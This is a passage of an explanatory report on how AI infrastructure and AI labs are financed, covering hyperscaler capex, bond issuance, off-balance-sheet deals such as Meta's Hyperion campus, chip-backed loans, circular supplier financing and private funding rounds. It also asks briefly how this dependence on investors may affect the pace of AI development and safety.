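# Investor demand for AI infrastructure and what it implies for the pace of AI development

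## Why advanced AI depends on outside capital

Artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure consists of the chips, data centres and power equipment that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Most of it belongs to a few very large American technology companies. Their yearly spending on buildings and equipment has grown about fivefold since 2022, faster than the cash their businesses bring in, and they now fund part of this spending with investors' money. Younger companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop leading AI models, have relied on investors from the start.

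The amount of capital those investors supply affects the pace of AI development, because a developer with more computing capacity (compute) can train larger models and run more experiments. It also affects safety, because faster growth in capabilities leaves researchers and governments less time to find out what can go wrong.

### Who pays whom

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga divide the AI industry into companies that sell hardware, companies that own data centres and rent out compute, and companies that make AI models.

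Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sells graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture most of the advanced chips, and firms such as Dell build them into servers. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the giant data-centre owners: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are specialist companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use the computing power to develop models, and sell access by subscription or by the amount of text processed.

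Money moves through the industry like this:

> Consumers and businesses → AI labs → hyperscalers and neoclouds → server makers and chip designers → chip factories
>
> Investors → AI labs, hyperscalers and neoclouds

In practice, the same company can own data centres, rent them and invest in AI labs. Google and Meta own both data centres and labs. Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds when their own buildings are full, and they invest in the labs that rent from them. Microsoft put more than $13bn into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon part-owns Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Some of a cloud company's AI revenue may therefore be money that it or other investors put into the labs. This makes a full data centre weaker evidence of demand from final customers than it looks.

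### What the money buys

Chips are the largest cost. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern server rack with 72 GPUs costs about $4.5m to get up and running, including land, building, electrical systems and liquid cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs then come to only about $0.2m a year, so nearly all the spending comes before the rack starts operating.

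In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet similarly spent about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty years, according to company remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Such spending on long-lasting assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. In addition to this spending, Alphabet signed a $9.9bn agreement in January 2026 to buy electricity from 2027 to 2047. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the filing for this agreement and many similar ones.

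An AI lab's largest costs are skilled staff and compute. It uses compute for training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and for inference, the computation needed to answer each customer request. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute from cloud companies, so they record it as a running cost, while the data center's owner records the capital expenditure.

### Why the bills come first

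A data-centre owner has to secure land, power and chips years before serving its first customer. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924bn of future purchase commitments, plus $152bn of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Six months earlier, Wachter and Wachter put the purchase commitments at $332bn. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that some of the new commitments extend past 2031.

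Oracle is the most exposed of the five. In the quarter to August 2026, it spent $28.5bn on capex, more than its total revenue of $19.3bn, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Customers had signed contracts worth $664bn in future revenue, but the finance chief expected only about half of that to become revenue within 36 months, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of Oracle's September earnings call. Labs also face a gap between spending and revenue, though a shorter one, because they pay for a training run before they have a model to sell.

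Once the chips are running, they can earn back their cost quickly, at least in theory. Carpinelli and colleagues found cloud companies quoting $6.6m to $10.1m a year for a rack like the one above, and estimated a payback period of close to one year. Even then, the owners would still need outside capital while they keep doubling their spending. A company that spends $100bn this year and earns all of it back next year would still be $100bn short if it planned to spend $200bn next year.

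One year is also a generous estimate, because it assumes that every chip is rented at every hour at quoted prices, and large customers negotiate their own terms. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, grew 39.3% to an annual rate of $184bn in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $52bn more than a year earlier. Amazon's capex in 2025 was $132bn. This suggests that Amazon would need two years or more of the extra sales to recover one year's spending, before paying for electricity or staff. The comparison is rough, because some of the capex went on warehouses and some of the new equipment was probably not bringing in revenue yet.

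### Free cash flow, shares and bonds

Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure (capex). In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations generated about $42.3bn and its capex was $51.4bn, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1bn. It reported a profit of $26.2bn for the same quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A highly profitable company can run out of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company buys $6bn of servers with a six-year life, it pays $6bn at once, but accountants subtract only $1bn a year from its profit.

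As a group, the hyperscalers still have positive free cash flow. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together generated $62.4bn in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1bn a year earlier. That total relies heavily on Microsoft. Amazon's free cash flow over the same period was minus $42.4bn (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were all negative.

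Companies depend on outside capital in different ways. Amazon or Alphabet could stop needing investors' money within a year or so by building less, and would still have income from shopping or advertising. A neocloud or an independent lab has no comparable business to support it.

A company that is short of cash can sell stock or borrow. Alphabet did both that quarter, selling $12.4bn of stock and $28.7bn of notes, a type of bond.

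A share is a unit of ownership in a company, so someone who holds 10 million of a company's 1 billion shares owns 1% of it. The share price multiplied by the number of shares gives the company's valuation, which at $200 a share would be $200bn. A higher valuation makes it cheaper to raise money. At $200 a share, this company can raise $10bn by issuing 50 million new shares. At $100, it would have to issue 100 million, and its existing owners would give up nearly twice as much of the company.

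A bond is a loan that investors can trade. For example, a buyer might pay $1,000 today for a company's promise to pay $1,050 in a year. The yield is the return a buyer earns at the bond's current price. At $1,000 this bond yields 5%, and if nervous holders sell it down to $990, the next buyer gets about 6%. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions. The credit spread is the extra yield that a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same maturity, so if the government pays 4% and the company 5.2%, the spread is 1.2 percentage points. The spread is roughly what lenders charge for the risk that the company will not repay them. Companies also borrow in less visible ways, through private loans, leases and separate entities that own a data centre on their behalf.

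### How large the spending is

Wachter and Wachter compiled capital spending figures for the five hyperscalers from company filings in June 2026. The table compares their figures with the guidance the companies had given by the end of October.

| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (latest guidance) | 2027 (June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
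| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | see below | 1,090 |

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, at a level that paid for ordinary cloud computing, warehouses and offices. It rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the June forecast was for it to nearly double in 2026.

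The forecast has held up and, if anything, was too low. Fitzgerald counts more than $210bn of capex in the third quarter for the four companies other than Oracle, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the year totals $720–740bn, compared with the June forecast of $690bn. Only Microsoft has come in lower, after cutting its plan by $5bn because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Oracle's guidance, which Holloway (2026) reports in *Oracle Q1 Results*, covers a different twelve months and can't be added directly to the others, but around $800bn is a reasonable estimate of the five companies' total for 2026.

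The 2027 column is less certain because no company had published a figure for that year, so Wachter and Wachter built estimates from signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth. For Oracle, they took the ratio of capex to revenue in the previous fiscal year, about 0.75, and applied it to the $90bn of revenue that Oracle expected in the year to May 2027, which gave $68bn. Oracle has since forecast capex of $90–95bn. It also told analysts, in 龙's account, that its net cash outlay would not exceed $70bn, presumably because customers pay for some of the equipment in advance. The estimate was therefore close to Oracle's net cash outlay but far too low for its total capex.

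Alphabet has since said it expects capex to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", but neither has given a figure. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts combined capex of more than $1.5tn in 2027 for nine American and Chinese companies, up from $957bn in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

### The comparison with the telecoms boom

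The five companies' capex rose from 0.6% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025, and the June forecast for 2026 is 2.4%. Wachter and Wachter compare this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP before crashing. They conclude that AI investment now exceeds that peak "by a wide margin".

That margin is uncertain because the capex figures are worldwide totals, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, while the GDP figure is for the United States alone. If the telecoms figure counts only investment inside the country, AI spending exceeds it only if more than about 62% of the 2026 total is spent there. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. American companies probably build a larger share than that at home, but the two booms could still be of similar size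 relative to the economy in 2026. The projected share of 3.4% in 2027 would remove most of this doubt.

The series also overstates AI spending in some respects and understates it in others. Amazon's $220bn includes robots and satellites, and Microsoft and Meta count some payments on leased equipment as capex, while the other three companies do not. But the series leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and the neoclouds, which together spent about $38bn in 2025, as well as chips that customers buy themselves and install at Oracle's sites. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the hardware in Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times its reported capex at the peak of the build-out. They also do not adjust for inflation, which hardly matters for a quantity that has grown this fast.

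Investment's share of GDP can also be mistaken for its contribution to growth. Much of the hardware is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised American growth in the first quarter of 2025 before this adjustment, but Carpinelli and colleagues find that it added about 0.3 points once imports are subtracted. Over the first nine months of that year, that contribution averaged about a fifth of all growth. This is a large share for one industry, but far less than was implied by the common claim at the time that AI spending was sustaining the whole economy.

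### What the dependence on investors raises

This dependence raises three questions about how fast AI will develop. The first is how much more capital is available, and how much faster AI would advance if developers had it. The second is what we can infer from share prices, bond yields and companies' spending plans about what investors and managers expect from AI, and perhaps when they expect it. These should be informative because, as Wachter and Wachter point out, companies spending on this scale risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The third is whether a lab that needs shareholders and lenders to keep funding its training runs will spend less on safety, or release a model sooner, than it otherwise would.

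## How data centres are paid for

A company that builds data centres usually starts with the funding that carries the fewest obligations. It spends cash from its own business, then borrows in its own name, then sells new shares. It then turns to deals in which a separate entity owns the buildings or the chips, and to loans from suppliers that want to sell more equipment. Companies don't always follow this order, and the largest now use several sources at once. Neoclouds and young AI labs have to start further down the list because they have little spare cash and weak credit ratings or none.

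### Operating cash

When a company pays for a data centre out of its profits, shareholders supply the money indirectly, since the company could otherwise pay it out to them. They are promised no return, and they bear the whole loss if the data centre earns too little. This is the easiest money for managers to spend, because no lender has to approve the project. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, shows that the five hyperscalers' profits used to cover their investment and that they carried much less debt than other American companies.

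Hyperscalers can fund data centres internally only up to the cash their businesses bring in, and capex now exceeds that amount at several of the five. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects their combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200bn in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages investment-grade bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold some of the hyperscalers' debt. If the forecast is right, the companies will need at least $200bn in outside funding in 2027, plus enough to repay any bonds that fall due.

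Brill finds the borrowing manageable so far. Hyperscaler debt has risen by $365bn since the end of 2024, while EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) has grown by $323bn. But this comparison makes the debt look safer than it is, because EBITDA leaves out the cost of equipment wearing out. A company that must replace its chips every few years can't spend all of its EBITDA on repaying lenders.

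### Investment-grade bonds

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB-minus count as investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield, or "junk". Pension funds, insurers and bond funds supply most of the money in the investment-grade market, partly because their own rules often keep them from buying junk. In February 2026, Moody's gave Microsoft its top grade and placed Alphabet, Meta and Amazon two to four steps lower (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026). Oracle was only two steps above junk.

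Buyers of these bonds have a claim on the whole company, so Meta could still pay its bondholders out of advertising income if all its AI projects failed. Bondholders lose money if the company goes bankrupt, or if they have to sell after yields have risen. The loss from higher yields can be large on long bonds. If a 30-year bond pays 6% and investors start to require 6.9%, its price falls by about 11%.

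The hyperscalers quickly became major borrowers. According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), they accounted for 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but over 15% of new issuance in 2026 up to early May. In November the Bank estimated they would issue more than $305bn of bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, as reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

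The 15% and 8% shares are not directly comparable. If $305bn is 8% of the total, the total is about $3.8tn. Brill puts all US corporate bond issuance at $1.9tn for the first eight months of the year, so the Bank's November figure probably covers the whole world. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank had also added SpaceX to its list of hyperscalers. The fund manager Vanguard has a more consistent series, cited in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. It shows that the five companies supplied 2% of new US investment-grade bonds in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026.

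The $305bn estimate looks about right. Brill's totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle come to roughly $229bn, but they leave out a burst of sales in late October and November. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the trade publication Data Centre Dynamics, lists $25bn from Microsoft, $10bn from Oracle and €6bn from Alphabet. Meta borrowed $15bn and €9bn. These amounts would bring the total to around $295bn, if none is already in Brill's figures.

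### What investors now charge

Meta has sold bonds often enough to show how investor demand has changed. The table combines figures from 龙 for 2025, from 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) for the two dollar sales in 2026, and from Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026).

| Meta bond sale | Amount sold | Peak orders | Orders per unit sold | Spread on longest bond |
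|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $30bn | $125bn | 4.2 | n/a |
| April 2026 | $25bn | $96bn | 3.8 | about 1.3 points |
| November 2026, dollars | $15bn | $58bn | 3.9 | 2.2 points |
| November 2026, euros | €9bn | €53bn | 5.9 | n/a |

Meta had to offer a spread nearly 0.9 percentage points wider in November than in April to attract about the same orders for its dollar bonds, which indicates that investors had become warier. The spread is better evidence of demand than the orders, because orders show demand only at the price on offer, and buyers who expect to receive a fraction of their order often ask for more than they want.

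Investors were wary only of certain borrowers. Spreads across the investment-grade market were still below 0.8 points in late November, according to Brill. Some of the gap comes from comparing a 30-year bond with an average over all maturities, but Meta also paid more than its closest rival. Ehsan's *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (2026) presumably compares spreads, since the coupons (fixed interest rates) differed by less, at 4.3% to 6.4% for Meta and 3.7% to 5.25% for Alphabet. Moody's had not lowered Meta's rating. It gave the new dollar bonds Aa3, the same grade as in February, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026).

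Meta has kept borrowing despite this. An extra 0.9 percentage points of interest on $15bn is $135m a year, about a thousandth of Meta's capex. At this level, the spread is a useful sign of what lenders fear but far too small to change how much Meta builds.

The amount of debt investors are willing to hold may limit borrowing sooner than its price does. Fund managers usually cap their exposure to any one borrower or industry. The Bank of England cites a Barclays projection that hyperscalers will issue $240bn of investment-grade bonds in 2026, compared with the $150–170bn of senior debt that the six largest US banks typically issue in a year. It also cites a JP Morgan forecast that technology will overtake banks as the largest sector in the dollar bond market by the end of the year. Borrowers have responded by looking for new lenders. Alphabet sold bonds in sterling and Swiss francs early in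 2026, which bankers took as a sign of nervousness about how much debt it would need, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Brill, meanwhile, is holding back cash, expecting AI bonds to get cheaper.

### New shares and credit lines

People who buy new shares have no promise of repayment, and if the company does badly they lose money before its lenders do. For the company, this makes shares the safest way to raise money, because it doesn't default if it pays no dividend.

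In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues thought that share sales might be slow and expensive, because AI valuations were volatile and new shares would dilute existing owners. Within six months Alphabet had raised just under $85bn by selling shares in a single quarter, according to the Bank of England. In the autumn Oracle completed a $20bn share sale and announced another $10bn, ServerNews reports, and Meta expanded plans for a sale that could reach $97.5bn, according to Reuters.

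The Bank on the whole welcomes companies raising money by selling shares, because equity absorbs losses and leaves them room to borrow more later. A company that has just raised $85bn in shares is also a safer borrower, so its next bond is easier to sell. But the amount a company can raise this way depends on its share price, and it may prefer to wait after a large fall. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4tn of market value, by Dow Jones' count, though prices then partly recovered.

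A credit line lets a company borrow without having to wait for funding, because lenders have agreed in advance to provide up to a fixed amount. According to ServerNews, Amazon has arranged a line of up to about $80bn for equipment, which it can use from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028, on top of $20bn of general-purpose lines. Amazon could therefore keep buying servers for a while even if investors stopped buying its bonds.

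### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes. In an off-balance-sheet deal, a separate entity borrows the money and owns the data centre, and the company that uses the site is officially just a tenant. In the usual form, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), outside investors put in some equity, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a lease. The entity borrows the rest from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions, and repays them out of the rent. The hyperscaler often adds a guarantee. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has taken on something very close to a debt without recording most of it.

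Lenders to such a vehicle depend on the tenant. According to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), written by lawyers who worked on several of these deals, the vehicle's bonds get a rating close to the tenant's own if the tenant is a highly rated hyperscaler that rents the whole site and guarantees either the rent or the site's value. If that support is missing, or begins only when the rent does, agencies rate the bonds as junk and the bondholders bear the risk that construction goes wrong.

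Investors seem to price even small differences in how a hyperscaler supports a project. They accepted a return about 0.2 percentage points lower on Beacon Point, a Texas project with a hyperscaler as direct tenant, than on River Bend in Louisiana, where a hyperscaler guarantees the rent of an unrated tenant. The two deals also differed in timing and construction terms, so the lease may not explain the whole gap.

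Private credit has grown quickly through deals like these. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit funds had over $200bn of outstanding loans to AI-related companies by early 2026, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. Those loans made up nearly 8% of the funds' lending. The Bank of England quotes an OECD estimate that the share of AI investment financed by private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

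The funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, about the same as the 6.1 they charged everyone else. Shareholders, meanwhile, were pricing AI companies for exceptional growth. A company with a small chance of enormous profits can deserve both a high share price and an ordinary loan rate, because a lender gets the same interest whether the company does fairly well or spectacularly well. So Aldasoro and colleagues don't quite have grounds to conclude that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits. The loan data also covers "big data" and cloud companies in general, many of which have nothing to do with building data centres.

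### Hyperion, worked through

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is developing in Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, would own 80% of it and Meta 20%. The cost of about $27bn covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips.

Nearly all the money for Meta and Blue Owl's data centre project is debt. A vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3bn, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The bond fund manager Pimco bought about $18bn of the debt, according to 龙, and Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3bn. The Information puts debt and equity together at nearly $30bn, so equity is less than $3bn, under a tenth of the total. Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7bn of cash at the start, so they must have borrowed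 most of that too. Meta contributed land and half-finished construction and received about $3bn in cash.

The debt is larger than Blue Owl's 80% share of the building costs, which would be $21.6bn. The rest of the debt presumably goes on interest. Meta pays no rent until 2029, and the bonds pay 6.58%, or about $1.8bn a year, according to the newsletter writer findvalue23 in *Study*.

Meta has signed a four-year lease for $12.3bn in total, or about $3.1bn a year, with options to renew up to 20 years. Repaying the $27.3bn of debt at 6.58% in equal instalments over 20 years takes about $2.5bn a year, so 20 years of rent would comfortably cover it. But if Meta left as soon as the lease allowed, after four years, the vehicle would still owe bondholders about $22bn, even if all the rent had gone to them.

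Meta covers the gap with a guarantee. If it leaves the campus during the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than a set threshold, Meta pays the difference, subject to certain conditions. The threshold is about $28bn and falls over time, according to the filings that Moody's quotes.

If Meta leaves when the threshold has fallen to $24bn and the campus is worth $15bn, it owes the $9bn difference, which together with the proceeds from selling the campus would cover the remaining debt. If the campus is worth $25bn, Meta owes nothing, and the vehicle can sell it or find another tenant. Because the lease renews in four-year blocks, Meta's last chance to leave is at about year 16, just as the guarantee ends. At almost every point, either a signed lease or the guarantee protects the bondholders.

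Meta carries most of the construction risk as well. According to findvalue23, it pays for cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget and owes full rent even if the site opens late, though it later gets credits. The bondholders' main risk is therefore that Meta can't pay, which is why S&P rated the bonds A+, only one step below Meta.

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. findvalue23 compares the 6.58% with a yield of 5.44% on Meta's ordinary bonds due in 2053. The difference is about $310m a year on the full debt. In return, Meta gets the option to walk away, which it describes as "long-term strategic flexibility", and keeps $27bn of debt off its balance sheet.

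### Is the guarantee a debt?

Under American accounting rules, a tenant records rent for a renewal period only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. It records a payout on this kind of guarantee only when it is "probable" that the lease will end and that the payment will fall due. If Meta thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing, it records neither the later rent nor the guarantee as a liability, even though it will either renew and pay rent, or leave and perhaps pay on the guarantee. Moody's said it might add such amounts to its own measure of a company's debt.

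S&P, which Beignet had hired to provide a rating, took the opposite view. It valued the guarantee at zero because an independent appraisal put the campus's value well above the threshold, IFR reports. Meta's auditor, EY, signed off on the accounts but called determining whether the vehicle belonged on Meta's balance sheet "especially challenging".

Moody's has the better argument, because an appraisal made during a data-centre shortage gives little idea of what the campus would sell for if Meta left. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing had fallen, and other tenants would then be scarce and the campus worth much less. The guarantee is therefore most likely to cost Meta money when its other AI investments are also doing badly.

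The same reasoning applies to many other leases. Moody's counted $969bn of lease commitments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, of which $662bn was for leases that had not yet begun. The Bank of England's November total adds up the hyperscalers' debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees and comes to just over $4tn, according to Faisal, who stresses that this is the companies' total exposure and not a forecast of losses. It includes bonds, which are certain to fall due, as well as guarantees that may never cost anything.

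Because lenders rely heavily on the tenant, the amount of this finance depends on how many leases and guarantees the hyperscalers can sign before rating agencies treat these commitments as ordinary debt. Oracle has the least room because its credit rating is already close to junk. Lenders have also become stricter. Brill says they now prefer finished buildings to construction sites and want faster repayment and stronger leases.

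### Loans against chips

Neoclouds and independent labs rarely own much besides their chips, so lenders take the chips as security. In October 2025 Elon Musk's xAI announced a $20bn deal of this kind (findvalue23). A separate vehicle buys Nvidia GPUs and leases them to xAI for five years. About $7.5bn is equity, including some $2bn from Nvidia, and about $12.5bn is debt from lenders such as Apollo Global Management, at a yield of about 12.5%. The lenders have a claim on the chips but not on xAI's other assets.

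Chips lose value faster than buildings, so the terms are much tougher than Hyperion's. Equity makes up more than a third of the money instead of less than a tenth, and the interest rate is nearly twice as high. The vehicle needs about $3.5bn of rent a year to repay $12.5bn over five years at 12.5% interest, in equal yearly instalments. If xAI stopped paying after two years, the vehicle would still owe about $8.4bn. Assuming the whole $20bn had gone on chips, the lenders would get their money back if the two-year-old chips sold for at least 42% of their original price. At a lower price, the lenders would lose money and the equity investors would lose everything.

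This kind of borrowing can quickly become expensive. The neocloud CoreWeave sold bonds paying 9.67%, and by early November 2026 their yield had jumped to 15%, according to ServerNews. Annual interest on $10bn of debt is $967m at the lower rate and $1.5bn at the higher one. CoreWeave's yield rose by more than five points from its original level, while Meta's spread rose by less than one point between April and November. A neocloud in CoreWeave's position may have to stop expanding even if customers want more computing power.

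AI borrowers have nevertheless found many lenders at the risky end of the market. They made up 1% of JP Morgan's index of US high-yield bonds at the end of 2025, but 41% of new high-yield issuance, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026, according to the Bank of England. Richer companies have begun to raise money against their chips as well. Amazon planned to transfer $8bn of AI chips to investors and immediately rent them back, ServerNews reports.

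### Suppliers that fund their customers

Sometimes the company that sells the equipment also provides the money to buy it. People call this circular financing, because the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. One example is a $42bn loan from the chip designer Broadcom to Anthropic, which, according to ServerNews, pays for infrastructure that includes Broadcom's own chips.

Suppose Anthropic spends $10bn of the loan on Broadcom chips. Broadcom reports $10bn of sales, just as it would if Anthropic had paid from its own cash. But Broadcom has received no new money, only a promise of repayment. If people and businesses later pay Anthropic enough to repay the loan, then the loan brought forward real demand. If they don't, Broadcom has given the chips away and will have to write off the money it expected to get back.

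Only the spending on Broadcom's own chips is circular in this way. The part of the $42bn spent on buildings or other companies' equipment is ordinary lending, though a chip company is an unusual lender.

Nvidia put about $2bn into the $20bn xAI vehicle, so it paid for at most a tenth of the chips it sold to the vehicle. The rest of the money came from other investors and lenders, who were not final customers but expected such customers to turn up. Even a deal with no supplier money in it can rest on the same expectation.

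A chip supplier can take more risk on a loan than a bank can. If $10bn of chips cost $4bn to make, a supplier that is never repaid loses the $4bn it spent, while a bank that lent the $10bn loses all of it. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the supplier could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash. Supplier loans are therefore most worrying when chips are plentiful and the supplier needs to create buyers. During a shortage, they may be a way to secure a large customer for years.

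The supplier's own resources limit how much it can lend, and its shareholders bear the loss if the customer fails. Other investors can also lose money, because they may have valued the supplier on sales that it paid for itself. The Bank of England warned in July that revenue forecasts for AI companies may include such sales. It was more worried by November, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others.

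### Long debts and short-lived chips

According to the Bank of England, most of the debt for AI infrastructure so far runs for more than ten years, and most of it has paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them. Lending for that long is less prudent than the buildings' decades-long lifespan suggests, because an AI data centre is worth little unless someone keeps installing new chips.

The chips cost far more than the building. Aldasoro and colleagues use the rule of thumb that equipment makes up three-quarters of a data centre's cost, which would mean about $80bn of equipment for Hyperion's $27bn of buildings. findvalue23's estimate of $35–42bn of Nvidia chips per gigawatt gives $72–87bn for the two gigawatts that S&P describes. Meta has to pay for the chips separately, and pay again when they wear out or become outdated. Moody's notes that key components last four to six years,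 so when the first lease ends Meta will be deciding on another huge hardware purchase as well as another four years of rent.

The chips' useful life is uncertain. The Bank finds that current shortages and demand for older chips support a long life, while rapid innovation and efficiency gains could shorten it. Shorter leases suggest that tenants are unsure too. Data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but IFR reports that fears of obsolete chips and doubts about AI's profitability have cut the initial term to as little as four years.

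Both sides may be right, because a chip can stay useful long after it stops earning enough to repay a loan. By Carpinelli and colleagues' estimates, running a rack costs so little compared with its rent that the rent could fall by 90% and the owner would still do better to keep it running. A lender who had counted on the original rent would be in serious trouble. Demand for older chips therefore shows that they are still useful, but only their rental prices can show whether they will earn enough to repay the debt. If power or space is short, the owner may also replace a working rack with a better one.

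The contract determines who bears the risk that chips need replacing before the financing is repaid. With an ordinary bond, the hyperscaler's shareholders bear it. Meta's longest euro bond falls due in 2065. If chips last about five years, Meta will have replaced its hardware seven times by then and will still be paying 6.4% on money it raised in 2026. At Hyperion, Meta again bears most of the risk, through the guarantee. In a deal like xAI's, the lenders and equity investors bear it directly, so they ask to be repaid within five years.

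JP Morgan estimates that AI chips may need over $2tn of funding in the next five years, according to the Bank of England. Loans that lasted as long as a chip would be shorter than most bond investors like, because pension funds and insurers want long bonds to match payments they have promised to make far in the future. Funding for chips may therefore run short while there is still plenty for buildings.

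## How AI labs raise money, from private rounds to the stock market

An independent AI lab has no advertising or shopping business to borrow against, so it raises most of its money by selling shares. OpenAI and Anthropic did this privately for years. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, which required it to publish its accounts. These give the clearest view so far of what a leading lab earns, spends and owes.

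### How a private round works

In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a few invited investors. It decides how much cash it needs and confidentially shows its accounts to some large funds. One of them, the lead investor, negotiates the price and terms, and others join at the same price. The company then issues the shares and collects the money, leaving its existing owners with a smaller percentage of the company.

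Investors in OpenAI's March 2026 round valued the company at $730bn before the new money arrived (the pre-money valuation) and committed $122bn. The sum is the $852bn post-money valuation reported in headlines. The new investors' share is 122/852, or about 14%.

In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) collected the table's figures from the companies' announcements. The revenue pace, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

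| Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Reported revenue pace | Valuation ÷ revenue pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | n/a | n/a |
| Anthropic Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | over $5bn | under 37 |
| Anthropic Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | about $24bn | 36 |
| Anthropic Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | over $47bn | under 21 |

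Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold in nine months, but its annualized revenue rose about ninefold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue by the end. OpenAI looks much more expensive on this measure. The two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently, which could explain some of the gap.

### Why the headline valuation runs high

An AI lab's headline valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, though the newest shares usually come with better terms than the rest. In February 2026, for example, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy $30bn of preferred shares in OpenAI. Holders of preferred shares typically have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

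Suppose an investor pays $10bn for preferred shares that make up a tenth of a company, which makes the headline valuation $100bn. If a buyer later acquires the company for $40bn, the investor gets the full $10bn back, which leaves $30bn for everyone else, or about $3.3bn for each remaining tenth. The investor paid for that protection as well as for a tenth of the company. If the protection accounted for 10% of the price, the company was worth about $90bn at the time of the investment. The same discount would take $85bn off OpenAI's valuation.

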